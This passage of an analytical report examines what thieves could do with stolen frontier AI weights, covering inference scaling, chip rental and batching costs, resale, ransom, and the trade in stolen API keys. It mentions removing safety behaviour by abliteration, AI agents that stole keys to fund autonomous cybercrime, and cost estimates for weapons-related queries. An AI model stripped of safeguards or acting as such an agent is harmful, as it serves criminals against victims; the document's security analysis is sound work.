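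Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. For Astra, this is about $10,000 per problem solved at the $300 limit and $44,000 over all attempts, although individual solutions cost between $47 and $1,384. Someone who doesn't know in advance which tasks the model can do must also pay for the failures. Developers' announcements can hide this cost. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to find its ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at Sol's prices. That averages $200 per solution, for problems OpenAI chose to announce.

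Only Astra got the larger budgets in Epoch AI's tests, so nobody knows whether Sol could have solved one of Astra's problems for $3,000. That comparison matters to a thief. Writing proofs in Lean also uses up some of the budget, and a model may find a correct argument but run out of money before it finishes the formal version. In one earlier case, an 18-page proof took 1.2 million lines of Lean.

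By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch AI lists no budgets for outside solutions, so these solutions don't show how much came from better weights and how much from more inference.

### Ability in the software around a model

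A model's results also depend on its scaffolding, which testers often call a harness. ARC-AGI-3 shows how large the effect can be. It is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all the games.

ARC Prize, which makes the ARC-AGI-3 games, tested Astra with two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness, used for every developer's models, carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with OpenAI's context management, at about $19,000. Those scores come from different reasoning settings, but at the maximum setting the gap was almost as wide,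 with scores of 62.7% and 98.6%.

The weights were the same, so the software accounts for the difference, and it also changed how much reasoning seemed to matter. With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at the low reasoning setting and 62.7% at the maximum. With OpenAI's context management, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none". Much of Astra's trouble with the standard harness came from losing track of earlier work, so someone who tested only that harness would overestimate how much it depends on long reasoning at these games.

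The weights still made a large difference. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives GPT-5.6 Sol's score with the standard harness as 7.8%, against Astra's 62.7%. In July, OpenAI had roughly tripled Sol's scores by keeping its reasoning and condensing its context (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Tripling 7.8% gives about 23%, still well below Astra's score without those settings.

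A thief might lack the developer's harness, but he could probably replace much of this one. OpenAI hides the model's reasoning from its customers, but a thief running the model on his own chips can save all of it. Software for condensing long conversations is public, and McFadyen and colleagues used a standard version in their tests. Strands Agents claims that its open-source harness raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the two scores may not be strictly comparable.

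### Tasks that gain from long reasoning

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five sets of tasks outside hacking, with budgets well above the usual ones.

| Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions across many subjects (Humanity's Last Exam) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
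| Tasks on a computer's command line (TerminalBench) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| Changes to real software (SWE-Bench Pro) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software gains are small partly because testers already use large token budgets for these tasks, so the larger budget was less than twice the usual one. AISI found a gain of about 25% on the two software sets when it raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens. A large starting budget doesn't explain the medical result, where more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The two large gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics figure is based on only 12 problems.

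Like Ord, AISI thinks long reasoning helps most where a model can check its work, and less where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable. The effect of feedback is clearest on expert questions, where repeated tries added 25 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they didn't.

Even the 9 points are generous, because the researchers gave credit if any of a model's answers was correct, which doesn't help a thief who can't recognise the correct one. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most sets of tasks. They fell most in medicine, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

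Extra inference can go into one long attempt or many short ones. Splitting the budget across ten attempts raised scores by 19 points on expert questions and 28 on medical conversations, again counting a question as correct if any attempt got it right. In mathematics and software it added only 3 to 6 points, and three of the newer models did worse on the mathematics problems. This limits how much a large compute fleet can help with a single task. Astra's solutions to the Erdős problems took between 5 and 84 hours. A state with ten thousand times as many chips could run many more attempts but couldn't necessarily make any single attempt much better or faster.

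### Older exchange rates

Before researchers had these measurements, they used a rule of thumb to compare training with inference. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI studied this trade-off in 2023. Drawing on their work, Ord wrote that increasing inference compute tenfold improves performance as much as increasing pre-training compute 3 to 10 times, and that the gains often stop after inference has grown by a few factors of ten.

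Ord's own rule, which equates a hundredfold increase in inference with a 25-fold increase in pre-training, falls within that range. It amounts to an exchange rate of 0.7, used as an exponent:

equivalent increase in pre-training = (increase in inference)^0.7

Ten times as much inference compute is then equivalent to about five times as much pre-training compute. The older range of 3 to 10 times corresponds to exponents between about 0.5 and 1.

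A newer estimate is close to Ord's. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) calculated that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times the inference to match a better-trained one, which also gives an exponent of 0.7. However, the figure is based on a test of scientific knowledge in which the two models used 1.6 million and 111,300 tokens, a factor of 14, which gives an exponent nearer 0.9. The example also counts tokens rather than compute, and a model trained with less compute is often smaller and uses less compute per token.

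The rate differs greatly between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with about nine times as much compute as the other. On scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On another set of tasks the smaller model gained more, perhaps because those tasks were easy enough for it. In every period in the study, results levelled off once the token count was high enough.

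The exchange rate can't predict when that will happen. At a rate of 0.7, a model with a tenth of the training would need about 27 times as many tokens to do the same work. On The Last Ones, that would turn the minimum of 30 million tokens into about 800 million, eight times AISI's limit. Opus 4.6 was still completing more steps as it approached that limit, so a much larger budget might have let it finish. Sonnet 4.5 had already stopped improving, so more tokens would probably have done little for a thief who had only its weights.

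## What it costs to run a stolen frontier model

A thief who runs a stolen model pays for chips by the hour, whether or not they are busy. How much output he gets for the money depends on the size of the model, the speed of the chips and, above all, how many requests he can give them at once. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so the worked example here uses Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model that reached general release on 5 November 2026. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that it has 1.05 trillion weights, of which 52 billion are active for each token.

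Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. Most of the weights sit in groups called experts, and the model uses only a few experts for each token. That cuts the arithmetic to about a twentieth but doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may need different experts.

### Memory, and the chips that hold it

At 8 bits, each weight takes one byte, so the model needs 1.05 terabytes. At 4 bits it needs half that. The weights have to stay in the chips' fast memory, since reading them from a disk for every token would make the model uselessly slow. Nvidia's H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes and its newer B200 about 180, and both usually come eight to a server.

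| Chips | Precision | Total memory (GB) | Weights (GB) | Left over (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H200s | 8 bits | 1,128 | 1,050 | 78 |
| 8 B200s | 8 bits | 1,440 | 1,050 | 390 |
| 4 B200s | 4 bits | 720 | 525 | 195 |

The chips need the leftover memory for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results from each conversation so that the model needn't process all the text again for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of conversations. Eight H200s can therefore load Mistral Large 4 at 8 bits but have little room left for long reasoning. Spheron, a company that rents out chips, recommends eight H200s to run Moonshot's trillion-weight Kimi K2 models at 8 bits, or four B200s to run them at 4 bits on a tighter budget.

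Halving the precision halves the number of chips needed, but it may also make the stolen model less capable. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide to the previous Mistral model from the makers of a popular open-source serving program, recommends the 4-bit version mainly for texts of less than 64,000 tokens, because performance got worse on longer ones. Reasoning models produce long texts on hard tasks, so the cheaper setup is weakest on the tasks that need a large inference budget. This evidence comes from one model, and a better compression method might avoid the problem.

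### The hourly price

Chip rents rose steeply in 2026. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives implied market prices for late November, and Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports what the cloud company Nebius charges customers who rent without a long contract. An owner pays much less than a renter. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* uses the research firm's own estimates of what chips cost their owners, which it lists for the largest cloud companies.

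| Nvidia chip | Implied market rent, 28 November | Nebius, from 1 October | Cost to a very large owner, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | $4.50 | $1.17 |
| H200 | $6.88 | $5.40 | $1.22 |
| B200 | $9.52 | $8.50 | $1.73 |
| B300 | $10.85 | $9.50 | $2.26 |

All prices are per chip per hour and are rough, because rental markets are patchy and each index measures something different. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that customers were paying $2.74 for an H100 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. A small, anonymous customer is more likely to pay the advertised price.

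At the late November rate, renting a server with eight B200s costs $76 an hour, or about $670,000 a year. The largest cloud companies would pay about $121,000 a year to own and run the same server. A state with its own data centres could perhaps get close to that figure. A gang that bought one server could not, because it would pay more for the hardware and have to find somewhere to house, power and cool it.

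A gang doesn't need the server for a year, though. For $10,000 it can rent one for about five and a half days.

If a stolen closed model had five trillion weights, which is a guess, running it at 8 bits per weight would take at least four B200 servers with very fast links between them. Renting them would cost about $305 an hour. At that rate, $10,000 would last 33 hours, so someone who needed the model for only a day could still afford it.

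### Why a busy server is so much cheaper per token

To produce a token, a chip must fetch the active weights from its memory and then multiply by them. Fetching takes far longer. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simple formula for the time a chip spends on each token:

chip time per token = the larger of (size of weights ÷ (requests × memory speed)) and (2 × number of weights ÷ arithmetic speed)

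The important term is the number of requests, because a chip can use the weights it has fetched for many requests before it fetches the next ones. Serving several requests together is called batching.

Mistral Large 4 has 52 gigabytes of active weights at 8 bits. A B200 chip reads about 8 terabytes a second, so reading those weights takes 6.5 milliseconds of chip time for each token, while the arithmetic takes about 0.023 milliseconds. Someone running a single request at a time is therefore paying for arithmetic units that are idle more than 99% of the time.

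In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the cost per token would keep falling until about 280 requests shared each fetch of the weights. Beyond that, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and more requests don't make tokens cheaper. A mixture of experts needs many more requests to get the full saving, because different requests use different experts and so share fewer of the weights. If requests spread evenly over the experts, Mistral Large 4 would need several thousand at a time. Only a service with a great many users, or someone running a great many copies of an agent, has that many requests.

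SemiAnalysis measured large savings well before that point. On B200s, a trillion-weight Kimi model cost $0.292 per million tokens with about 9 requests at a time and $0.040 with about 736, a sevenfold difference. On a rack of 72 linked chips, the cost differed twelvefold between about 27 requests at a time and about 1,200. These prices look very low partly because they count tokens the model reads as well as tokens it writes, and in the test it read eight for every one it wrote.

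The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its models read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion over 24 hours, using an average of about 227 servers with eight H800 chips each, according to The Decoder. DeepSeek put the cost at $87,072 for the day, assuming a rent of $2 per chip per hour. That comes to about 52 cents per million tokens written, with the reading included. At night, when fewer customers were online, DeepSeek moved servers to research and training, so it didn't pay for idle chips. A state with a large compute fleet could do the same, but a small group with a rented server pays for it even when it sits idle while they read the output.

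One of DeepSeek's servers generated 14,800 output tokens a second. A lone user gets far fewer from the same machine. According to Erdil, the fastest commercial service running Meta's Llama 3 70B on Nvidia chips in 2024 gave each user about 150 tokens a second. The next table uses assumed speeds of 100 tokens a second for a lone user of Mistral Large 4 and 10,000 for a busy server. Its costs are for eight B200s, at the November rent and at the large owner's cost.

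| Tokens written per second | Tokens in a year | Cost per million, rented | Cost per million, large owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (one request at a time) | 3.2 billion | $212 | $38 |
| 1,000 | 32 billion | $21 | $3.80 |
| 10,000 (hundreds of requests) | 315 billion | $2.10 | $0.38 |

A lone renter pays more than 500 times as much per token as a large owner with full servers. Batching accounts for a factor of 100, and owning the servers instead of renting them accounts for a further factor of 5.5.

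Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens. To match that price, a renter would have to keep his server busy with hundreds of requests, day and night. Spheron similarly puts the cost of running Kimi K2 on eight rented H200s at $5.21 per million tokens, against a blended $1.56 from Moonshot's own service. Spheron has an interest in selling the chips, so its finding that they are the more expensive option is fairly credible. A thief with a small workload therefore saves no money and gains only freedom from the developer's controls.

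A fleet of 100,000 B200s would cost the large owner about $1.5 billion a year to run. At 10,000 tokens a second per server, it would generate about 3.9 quadrillion tokens a year. That is more than a million times the lone renter's output for roughly 2,300 times the yearly bill. Renting the fleet at November prices would cost about $8.3 billion a year, if the market could supply it at all.

### How much the lone user's penalty matters

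The penalty is large, at $212 per million tokens, but it applies only to the tokens a model writes one after another. In long agent tasks, such as AISI's simulated network attack, most of the tokens are reread text, and Mistral charges only $0.07 per million tokens for cached text, a thirtieth of its price for output.

No model has finished that network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. Suppose 28 million of them are cached text, one million are new input and one million are output. At Mistral's prices the run would cost less than $5, though nothing suggests that Mistral Large 4 could finish the attack. If all 30 million tokens were output, the cost would be $63. Someone renting hardware for their own use and generating 100 tokens a second would need a little under three hours to produce the million output tokens, at about $210 in rent, plus some time to process the input. That is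 roughly forty times the cost at Mistral's prices, but a criminal could easily afford it.

A thief can also batch his own requests. If he starts a hundred attempts at the same problem, the server processes them together, as it would requests from a hundred users, and his cost per token drops sharply. Each attempt needs its own cache, so the memory left after loading the weights limits how many he can run at once. If his task requires a single long chain of reasoning, he can't batch it, and his cost per token stays high.

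A rich thief can't speed up such a chain of reasoning much either. Spreading a model over more chips shortens the time needed to fetch the weights, but the chips must exchange results several times in every layer, and these exchanges take longer as the group grows. Past a certain number, adding chips makes the model slower. For a dense model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits, Erdil's formula gives a limit of about 26 H100s and a top speed of about 240 tokens a second, even with unlimited network bandwidth. At that speed, a million tokens of unbroken reasoning would take over an hour.

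### What the attackers' budgets would buy

RAND's budgets for its five classes of attacker cover only the theft, but they are still a useful scale for judging running costs. Anthropic charges $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, one of the leading closed models. The table compares that with Mistral's price and the cost of renting one server with eight B200s.

| RAND class | Budget | Output tokens at $20 per million | Output tokens at $2.10 per million | Time on one rented server |
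|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | 50 million | 480 million | 13 hours |
| OC2 | $10,000 | 500 million | 4.8 billion | 5.5 days |
| OC3 | $1 million | 50 billion | 480 billion | 18 months |
| OC4 | $10 million | 500 billion | 4.8 trillion | 15 years |
| OC5 | $1 billion | 50 trillion | 480 trillion | 1,500 years |

The last row amounts to 1,500 servers for one year. Even an amateur's $1,000 would buy 30 million tokens at Anthropic's price. A professional's $10,000 would buy fewer than a billion tokens, and AISI suggests that a task that takes a skilled person a week needs on the order of a billion. With $1 million, a criminal group could run dozens of such tasks.

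List prices include profit, so they overstate what the tokens cost the seller. Erdil found that companies selling access to open-weight Llama models in 2024 appeared to charge less than twice their rental costs. Sellers of closed models face less direct competition and have research to pay for, so their margins may well be wider. A thief doesn't pay the seller's profit margin but loses the batching and probably the developer's best serving software. The list price is as likely to understate a small thief's costs as to overstate them, but it almost certainly overstates the costs of a state with full servers.

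RAND's 2024 estimate of $5 per million tokens falls between the two list prices, so it remains a good estimate of the price per token.

### Whether the burden lasts

These costs are all for a single point in time, and the cost of getting a given result from AI has been falling fast. In February 2026, Ord and Epoch AI disagreed about how this decline affects the burden of inference.

Ord argued that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, so whoever wants the improvement must pay for the extra tokens every time. He also thought that reinforcement learning itself gave poor returns, based on two charts that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the model's score on a mathematics test from about 20% to about 80%, while a hundredfold increase in training raised it from about 33% to about 66%. At that rate,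 matching the gain from 100 times the inference would take 10,000 times the training. If Ord is right, developers will keep relying on inference, and users will keep paying for it.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that new, harder tasks are expensive at first but don't stay that way. Costs fall because developers train smaller models to imitate bigger ones, serve each token more cheaply, and teach models to reason more briefly, and because new chips do more arithmetic per dollar. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on the FrontierMath test. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, or about fivefold at an annual rate. Epoch AI estimates that costs overall fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the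 faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

Epoch AI also doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI's charts had no numbers on the compute axis, Ord had only a few points to read, and better training methods can make the curve much steeper. If reinforcement learning has become more efficient since o1, developers can put more ability into the weights for the same money, and anyone who steals the weights gets that added ability too.

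Estimates of how fast prices are falling vary widely. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the price per token at a fixed level of ability fell about 50-fold a year. It now considers that evidence less than ideal, because it left out reasoning models and the benefits of longer outputs, and because developers may have tuned cheap models to the tests. The research group MIT FutureTech estimates a 5- to 10-fold fall each year, in line with Epoch AI's newer figure. Meanwhile, the cost of running the newest models on benchmarks has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. So a given task gets cheaper, while the hardest tasks AI can do at the time get more expensive. Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because Ord describes costs at the frontier and Epoch AI describes the cost of a fixed task.

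A thief usually has a particular task in mind, which favours Epoch AI's way of looking at it. The time until he can afford it is

years = log(cost ÷ budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

A small group with $10,000 could run a stolen model on a task that now costs $1 million once costs fall a hundredfold. That would take 1.2 years if costs fall fiftyfold a year, 2 years if they fall tenfold, and 2.9 years if they fall fivefold. Costly inference therefore delays a patient group by a couple of years on such a task, provided costs keep falling. Epoch AI thinks the fall might slow. Models below some size may never be good at long, varied tasks, however well developers train them, and small models that imitate large ones tend to be brittle. Such models also do unusually well on benchmarks, so the measured fall may be faster than the real one.

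These rates overstate how fast costs would fall for a thief who waits to run a stolen model. Much of the fall comes from newer models that are smaller or reason more briefly, while the stolen weights stay the same. He can compress them, or use them to train a smaller model if he has the skill and the chips. Otherwise he gains only from better serving software and cheaper computing. If those two cut his costs by two-thirds a year (a guess), he couldn't afford the same task for 4.2 years.

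Renting the same chips to run a stolen model cost more as 2026 went on, though sources differ on how much. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that show rents up 160% since January for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), which uses another firm's data, shows a much smaller rise for the B200, from just under $5 an hour in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August.

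Newer chips lower the cost per token. For DeepSeek's R1 model at 40 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* gives $1.19 per million tokens on H100s and $0.08 on GB300s, a recent rack-scale system. That is a fifteenfold saving for a large owner. A renter would save less, because the newest chips cost the most to rent. If a GB300 rents for about as much as a B300, the renter's saving at November prices is closer to eightfold.

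The big price falls help the thief mostly by giving him cheaper models that he doesn't have to steal. When the cost of a task drops from $1 million to $10,000 in two or three years, the model that does it for $10,000 will probably be a new one, and it may be free to download.

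## What criminals and small groups gain

A small group could profit from stolen weights by running the model without safeguards, selling access to it, demanding a ransom, publishing the weights, or using the model on a few tasks that matter a great deal to the group. Most of these options don't need long reasoning. Dave Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* covers most of these motives, but not extortion. He wrote his list in a little over an hour, largely with states in mind, and thinks attackers with few resources are very unlikely to be able to steal a frontier model. Even if they could, he wouldn't be concerned about them, because he thinks states would be worse.

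Small groups may still gain a lot from stolen weights, although states can do far more with them. A state has cities, trade and allies to lose, so a terrorist cell that wants to kill as many people as possible might use the model in ways that no state would.

### Use without safeguards or monitoring

Someone who runs their own copy of a model escapes the provider's controls and can train the model to stop refusing requests, which Banerjee also lists as a motive for theft. Much of the misuse this allows, such as writing phishing emails, doesn't require long reasoning, and even an amateur could afford it.

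Criminals can already get a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that the security firm Bitsight followed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and found that mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums rank models by how readily they comply, and some remove the safety behaviour themselves using a technique called abliteration.

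Forum talk is an imperfect guide to what criminals do. Still, someone who mainly wants a compliant model has little reason to break into an AI company, because he can download one. The compliant models he can download aren't as capable as the best closed ones. A stolen account gives him that capability, but the provider can still see his requests and cut him off. Only the stolen weights give him both the capability and privacy.

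### Selling access

Reselling access to a stolen model takes a lot of inference even if no customer wants long reasoning, because the thief has to run the model for all of them. A small budget won't cover that for long unless the customers pay enough, and Banerjee argues that they wouldn't, because a seller without the developer's chips and economies of scale can't match its prices. The seller might do better with a model that the public can't buy yet, but Banerjee expects the developer to respond by releasing its best model and winning the customers back. Banerjee's example is Russia, and a gang with one rented server would be in a much weaker position.

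The gang would also have to compete with criminals who resell access to frontier models. According to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, Google's researchers found sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. Some promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account. Help Net Security reports that a resale service called Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google's researchers think Jet Night can profit only by using stolen keys. Its monthly fee wouldn't cover one hour's rent for a server with eight B200s. Because these sellers pay little or nothing for inference, anyone who rents chips to run stolen weights would struggle to match their prices.

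Public resale would also expose the thief. Banerjee points out that a developer could train its model to respond in a distinctive way to a secret passphrase. The developer could then type the passphrase into a suspicious service to see whether it was running the developer's model. The thief could instead sell only to a few customers he trusts, but then his server would be idle most of the time and each token would cost him far more.

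A thief could avoid the cost of running the model by selling the stolen weights to a government with its own chips. Banerjee suggests that some countries might pay more than $100 million, but gives reasons to doubt this, including that open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind.

### Ransom and publication

Extortion requires almost no computing power. The thief can prove that he has the weights by sending the developer a small piece of the file, then threaten to publish the rest. The developer has a good reason not to pay, since the thief can't prove that he has deleted every copy. Ransomware gangs that threaten to publish a company's documents can't prove this either, and some of their victims pay anyway. The ransom would depend on what the developer stood to lose, so a gang with no chips could demand as much as a gang with thousands. Extortion could be the most profitable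 option for a gang that managed the theft.

Expensive inference lowers the ransom only indirectly, by reducing the harm that publishing the model would do to the developer. Fewer people could afford to run it at full strength, but the developer's richest competitors still could, and they are probably the ones the developer worries about most.

A group might also publish the weights for free because it believes that AI models should be open. Banerjee thinks activists could do this, but a state probably wouldn't, because admitting to the theft would hurt it diplomatically. The activists would have to pay for storage and an upload, but not for running the model. Companies and governments with large data centres would get the most use from the weights, but after one successful theft every other small group could download them too, including groups that could never have broken in themselves.

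### A few valuable tasks

Long reasoning matters most to a thief who wants the model to do something difficult, such as breaking into a company's network. Even then, a small group can often afford it. One run of AISI's simulated network attack would cost a lone renter a few hundred dollars, assuming he had a model that could finish it. A gang with $1 million could pay for thousands of runs, and one success against a company that would pay a large ransom might be enough. Real networks have defenders, so a successful attack on one would probably cost much more than a simulated one.

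Advice on a single dangerous project may take even less inference, and this is the best reason to think small groups may gain more than a little. A group trying to make a weapon might want clear instructions and then help when something goes wrong. Suppose it asks 20 questions a day for six months, and the model writes 10,000 tokens for each, mostly reasoning. The total of about 36.5 million tokens would cost around $730 at $20 per million.

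A group running its own copy would rent chips by the hour instead. Using a server with eight B200s for an hour a day would cost about $14,000 over the six months, or about $56,000 if the stolen model needed four such servers. These sums would stop many individuals, but not a well-funded terrorist organisation. The group would pay less if it saved up its questions and asked them in batches.

So the price of inference does little to prevent this kind of use. Whether the group would gain much from the theft depends more on how much the stolen model's advice would help, and whether a free downloadable model would give nearly as good advice.

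### The trial with novices

A randomized trial published in February 2026 tested how much AI models from mid-2025 helped beginners in a laboratory. Among the 153 participants, 5.2% of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

The percentages fit four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, a rough calculation suggests that AI could have lowered the completion rate by as much as nine percentage points or raised it by as much as six. An increase of six points would nearly double the number of people who finished.

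The result is evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 model could easily turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. More than nine in ten participants failed with or without AI, which suggests that written advice didn't make up for a lack of practical skill. Ord's point about checking answers applies here too, since a beginner may lack the skill to tell which instructions are wrong.

The trial is much weaker evidence about a model stolen in late 2026. Models improved greatly after the trial, and a newer one might be better at spotting a beginner's mistakes. The trial also doesn't show what a group could do with a 2026 model after removing its safeguards. A group that recruited a trained scientist would start with skills the participants lacked. The scientist might gain more from expert advice than the participants did, because he could act on it, or less, because he already knew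 most of it.

### The free alternative

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models overall. In July, AISI put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. On average, then, a small group that steals a frontier model could download an equally capable one for free within a few months. If the cost of a task falls tenfold a year, waiting four months would also cut what the group pays for that task by more than half.

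Waiting four months for an open-weight model to catch up matters little to a weapons project that takes years, but it may matter much more to a hacker. When a new closed model can find flaws that older models miss, software companies can use it to find and fix many of those flaws during those months. A thief who has the weights in that time can look for flaws that nobody has fixed yet, while a hacker who waits for the open-weight model may find that some of the best targets are gone.

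The head start is longer if the thief takes an unreleased model. Banerjee sees decent value in stealing such a model, mainly because it could speed up the thief's own AI research. That speedup is worth a lot to a country trying to catch up but almost nothing to a gang, which would gain only the extra months of head start.

The average gap between open-weight and frontier models can also hide large differences between tasks, so an open-weight model may still fail at the one thing a particular group needs. The gap stays small only while a few companies keep publishing the weights of models that are expensive to train. If they stopped, small groups would have to rely on older models, and stolen weights would become more valuable to them with each new generation.

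### The trade in stolen access

Investigators have mostly seen thieves steal access to running models. An API key lets a program use a paid AI service at the key owner's expense. In 2023, one person collected OpenAI keys that developers had left in public code and shared them with a chat group of more than 800 people, according to Dark Reading's *Cybercrooks Scrape OpenAI API Keys to Pirate GPT-4*. A year later, the security firm Sysdig found thieves using stolen cloud accounts to reach Anthropic's Claude. TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers* reports that Sysdig estimated such a theft could cost the victim up to $46,000 a day.

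By late 2026 the trade in stolen AI keys had become an organised business. Jamie Collier of Google told journalists that his team saw only a few cases at the start of the year but now sees a whole ecosystem, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. Some criminals break into companies, while others pool the stolen keys and charge subscribers to use them. One seller on a criminal forum offers a hacking tool called MONST3R-AI that has no model of its own. The buyer pastes in stolen keys, sets a spending limit and gives it a list of targets. Bitsight couldn't verify the seller's claim that the tool made 1,072 findings on 199 machines.

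Infobae reports that Wiz traced the use of two stolen keys. Someone tested each key with a single request within half an hour of the theft. Days later, users made about 800,000 calls with one key in 30 hours and about 1.7 million with the other in 13 hours. More than 1.7 million of the combined calls succeeded, and Wiz estimated their total cost at over $100,000 at list prices. That is roughly six cents per successful call, enough for 3,000 output tokens at $20 per million. This looks more like many ordinary requests than a few very long ones, but an AI agent working on a long task also makes many short calls, so the average doesn't show how much reasoning the users wanted.

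The Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026 came closer to a theft of weights. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes a notice from Fireworks saying that "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" were affected in a limited set of accounts (secrets are keys and other credentials). Claims Journal links this finding to the first of the two breaches.

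Fireworks thinks the attackers may have planned to resell access to models, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*. In the second breach, the intruder also ran an "unauthorized workload" on Fireworks' development machines, according to the company's notice, quoted by Greig.

One of the stolen keys led to a further attack, which required no model weights. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had given Fireworks a key to some stored data. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* summarises Cursor's account of the attack. The attacker used the key to copy records of old coding sessions, found credentials in some of them and used those to get into other Cursor systems. On 29 October he put a doctored version of an Anthropic programming tool on Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about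 11 hours and reached up to 5,000 users.

On 16 October, an intruder broke into an old part of OpenCode Console, a service that stores customers' keys for other companies' models, and stole keys. OpenCode, which makes software for programming with AI agents, said the incident affected 1.4% of Console users and warned them by email that their keys might be exposed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. Some customers found unauthorised charges of hundreds of dollars, and several reported more than $1,000, according to UA.News' *OpenCode Console incident affected 1.4% of users*.

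OpenCode called the incident a large-scale distillation attack. In distillation, someone collects a model's answers and trains another model on them. If OpenCode is right, the thief was copying some of the closed models' abilities without obtaining their weights, and the victims were paying for the inference. But the company didn't explain how the attack worked, and some experts doubted the description because nobody had proved that the thief used the keys for distillation. Reselling access would also have produced unauthorised charges.

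### Why criminals take access

Criminals may prefer access to a model over its weights because they can't afford to run inference themselves, or because frontier weights are too hard to steal. There is some evidence for both.

Google's September 2026 threat report described the cost of powerful AI as attackers' main obstacle, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*. The average price of AI accounts on underground forums had more than doubled that year. In one case, an intruder in a company's cloud account requested a larger allowance of Nvidia chips and ran several large machines at the company's expense.

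Stronger evidence comes from LB.ua's report that criminal and state-linked groups break into companies' servers and install their own models there. These groups already have the weights, so the difficulty of stealing weights can't explain why they take other people's chips. Saving money may not be their only reason, though. One of the groups, a Chinese espionage team, might care more about hiding behind someone else's server.

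Attackers can also use stolen API keys to run AI agents that steal more keys. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign in which AI agents searched the internet for poorly protected AI applications, took their keys and added the working ones to a shared pool. The agents used this pool for the inference they needed to keep searching. Amazon, which disrupted the campaign in November after about a month, links it to China with moderate confidence, so a small gang may not have been behind it.

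However, API keys are very easy to steal. Dark Reading reports that in 2023 the security firm GitGuardian counted more than 50,000 leaked OpenAI keys on the code-sharing site GitHub, and that a GitGuardian employee found some on another site in under two minutes. No one has found the weights of a leading closed model exposed in this way. If weights were that easy to steal, some criminals would surely take them, if only to demand a ransom.

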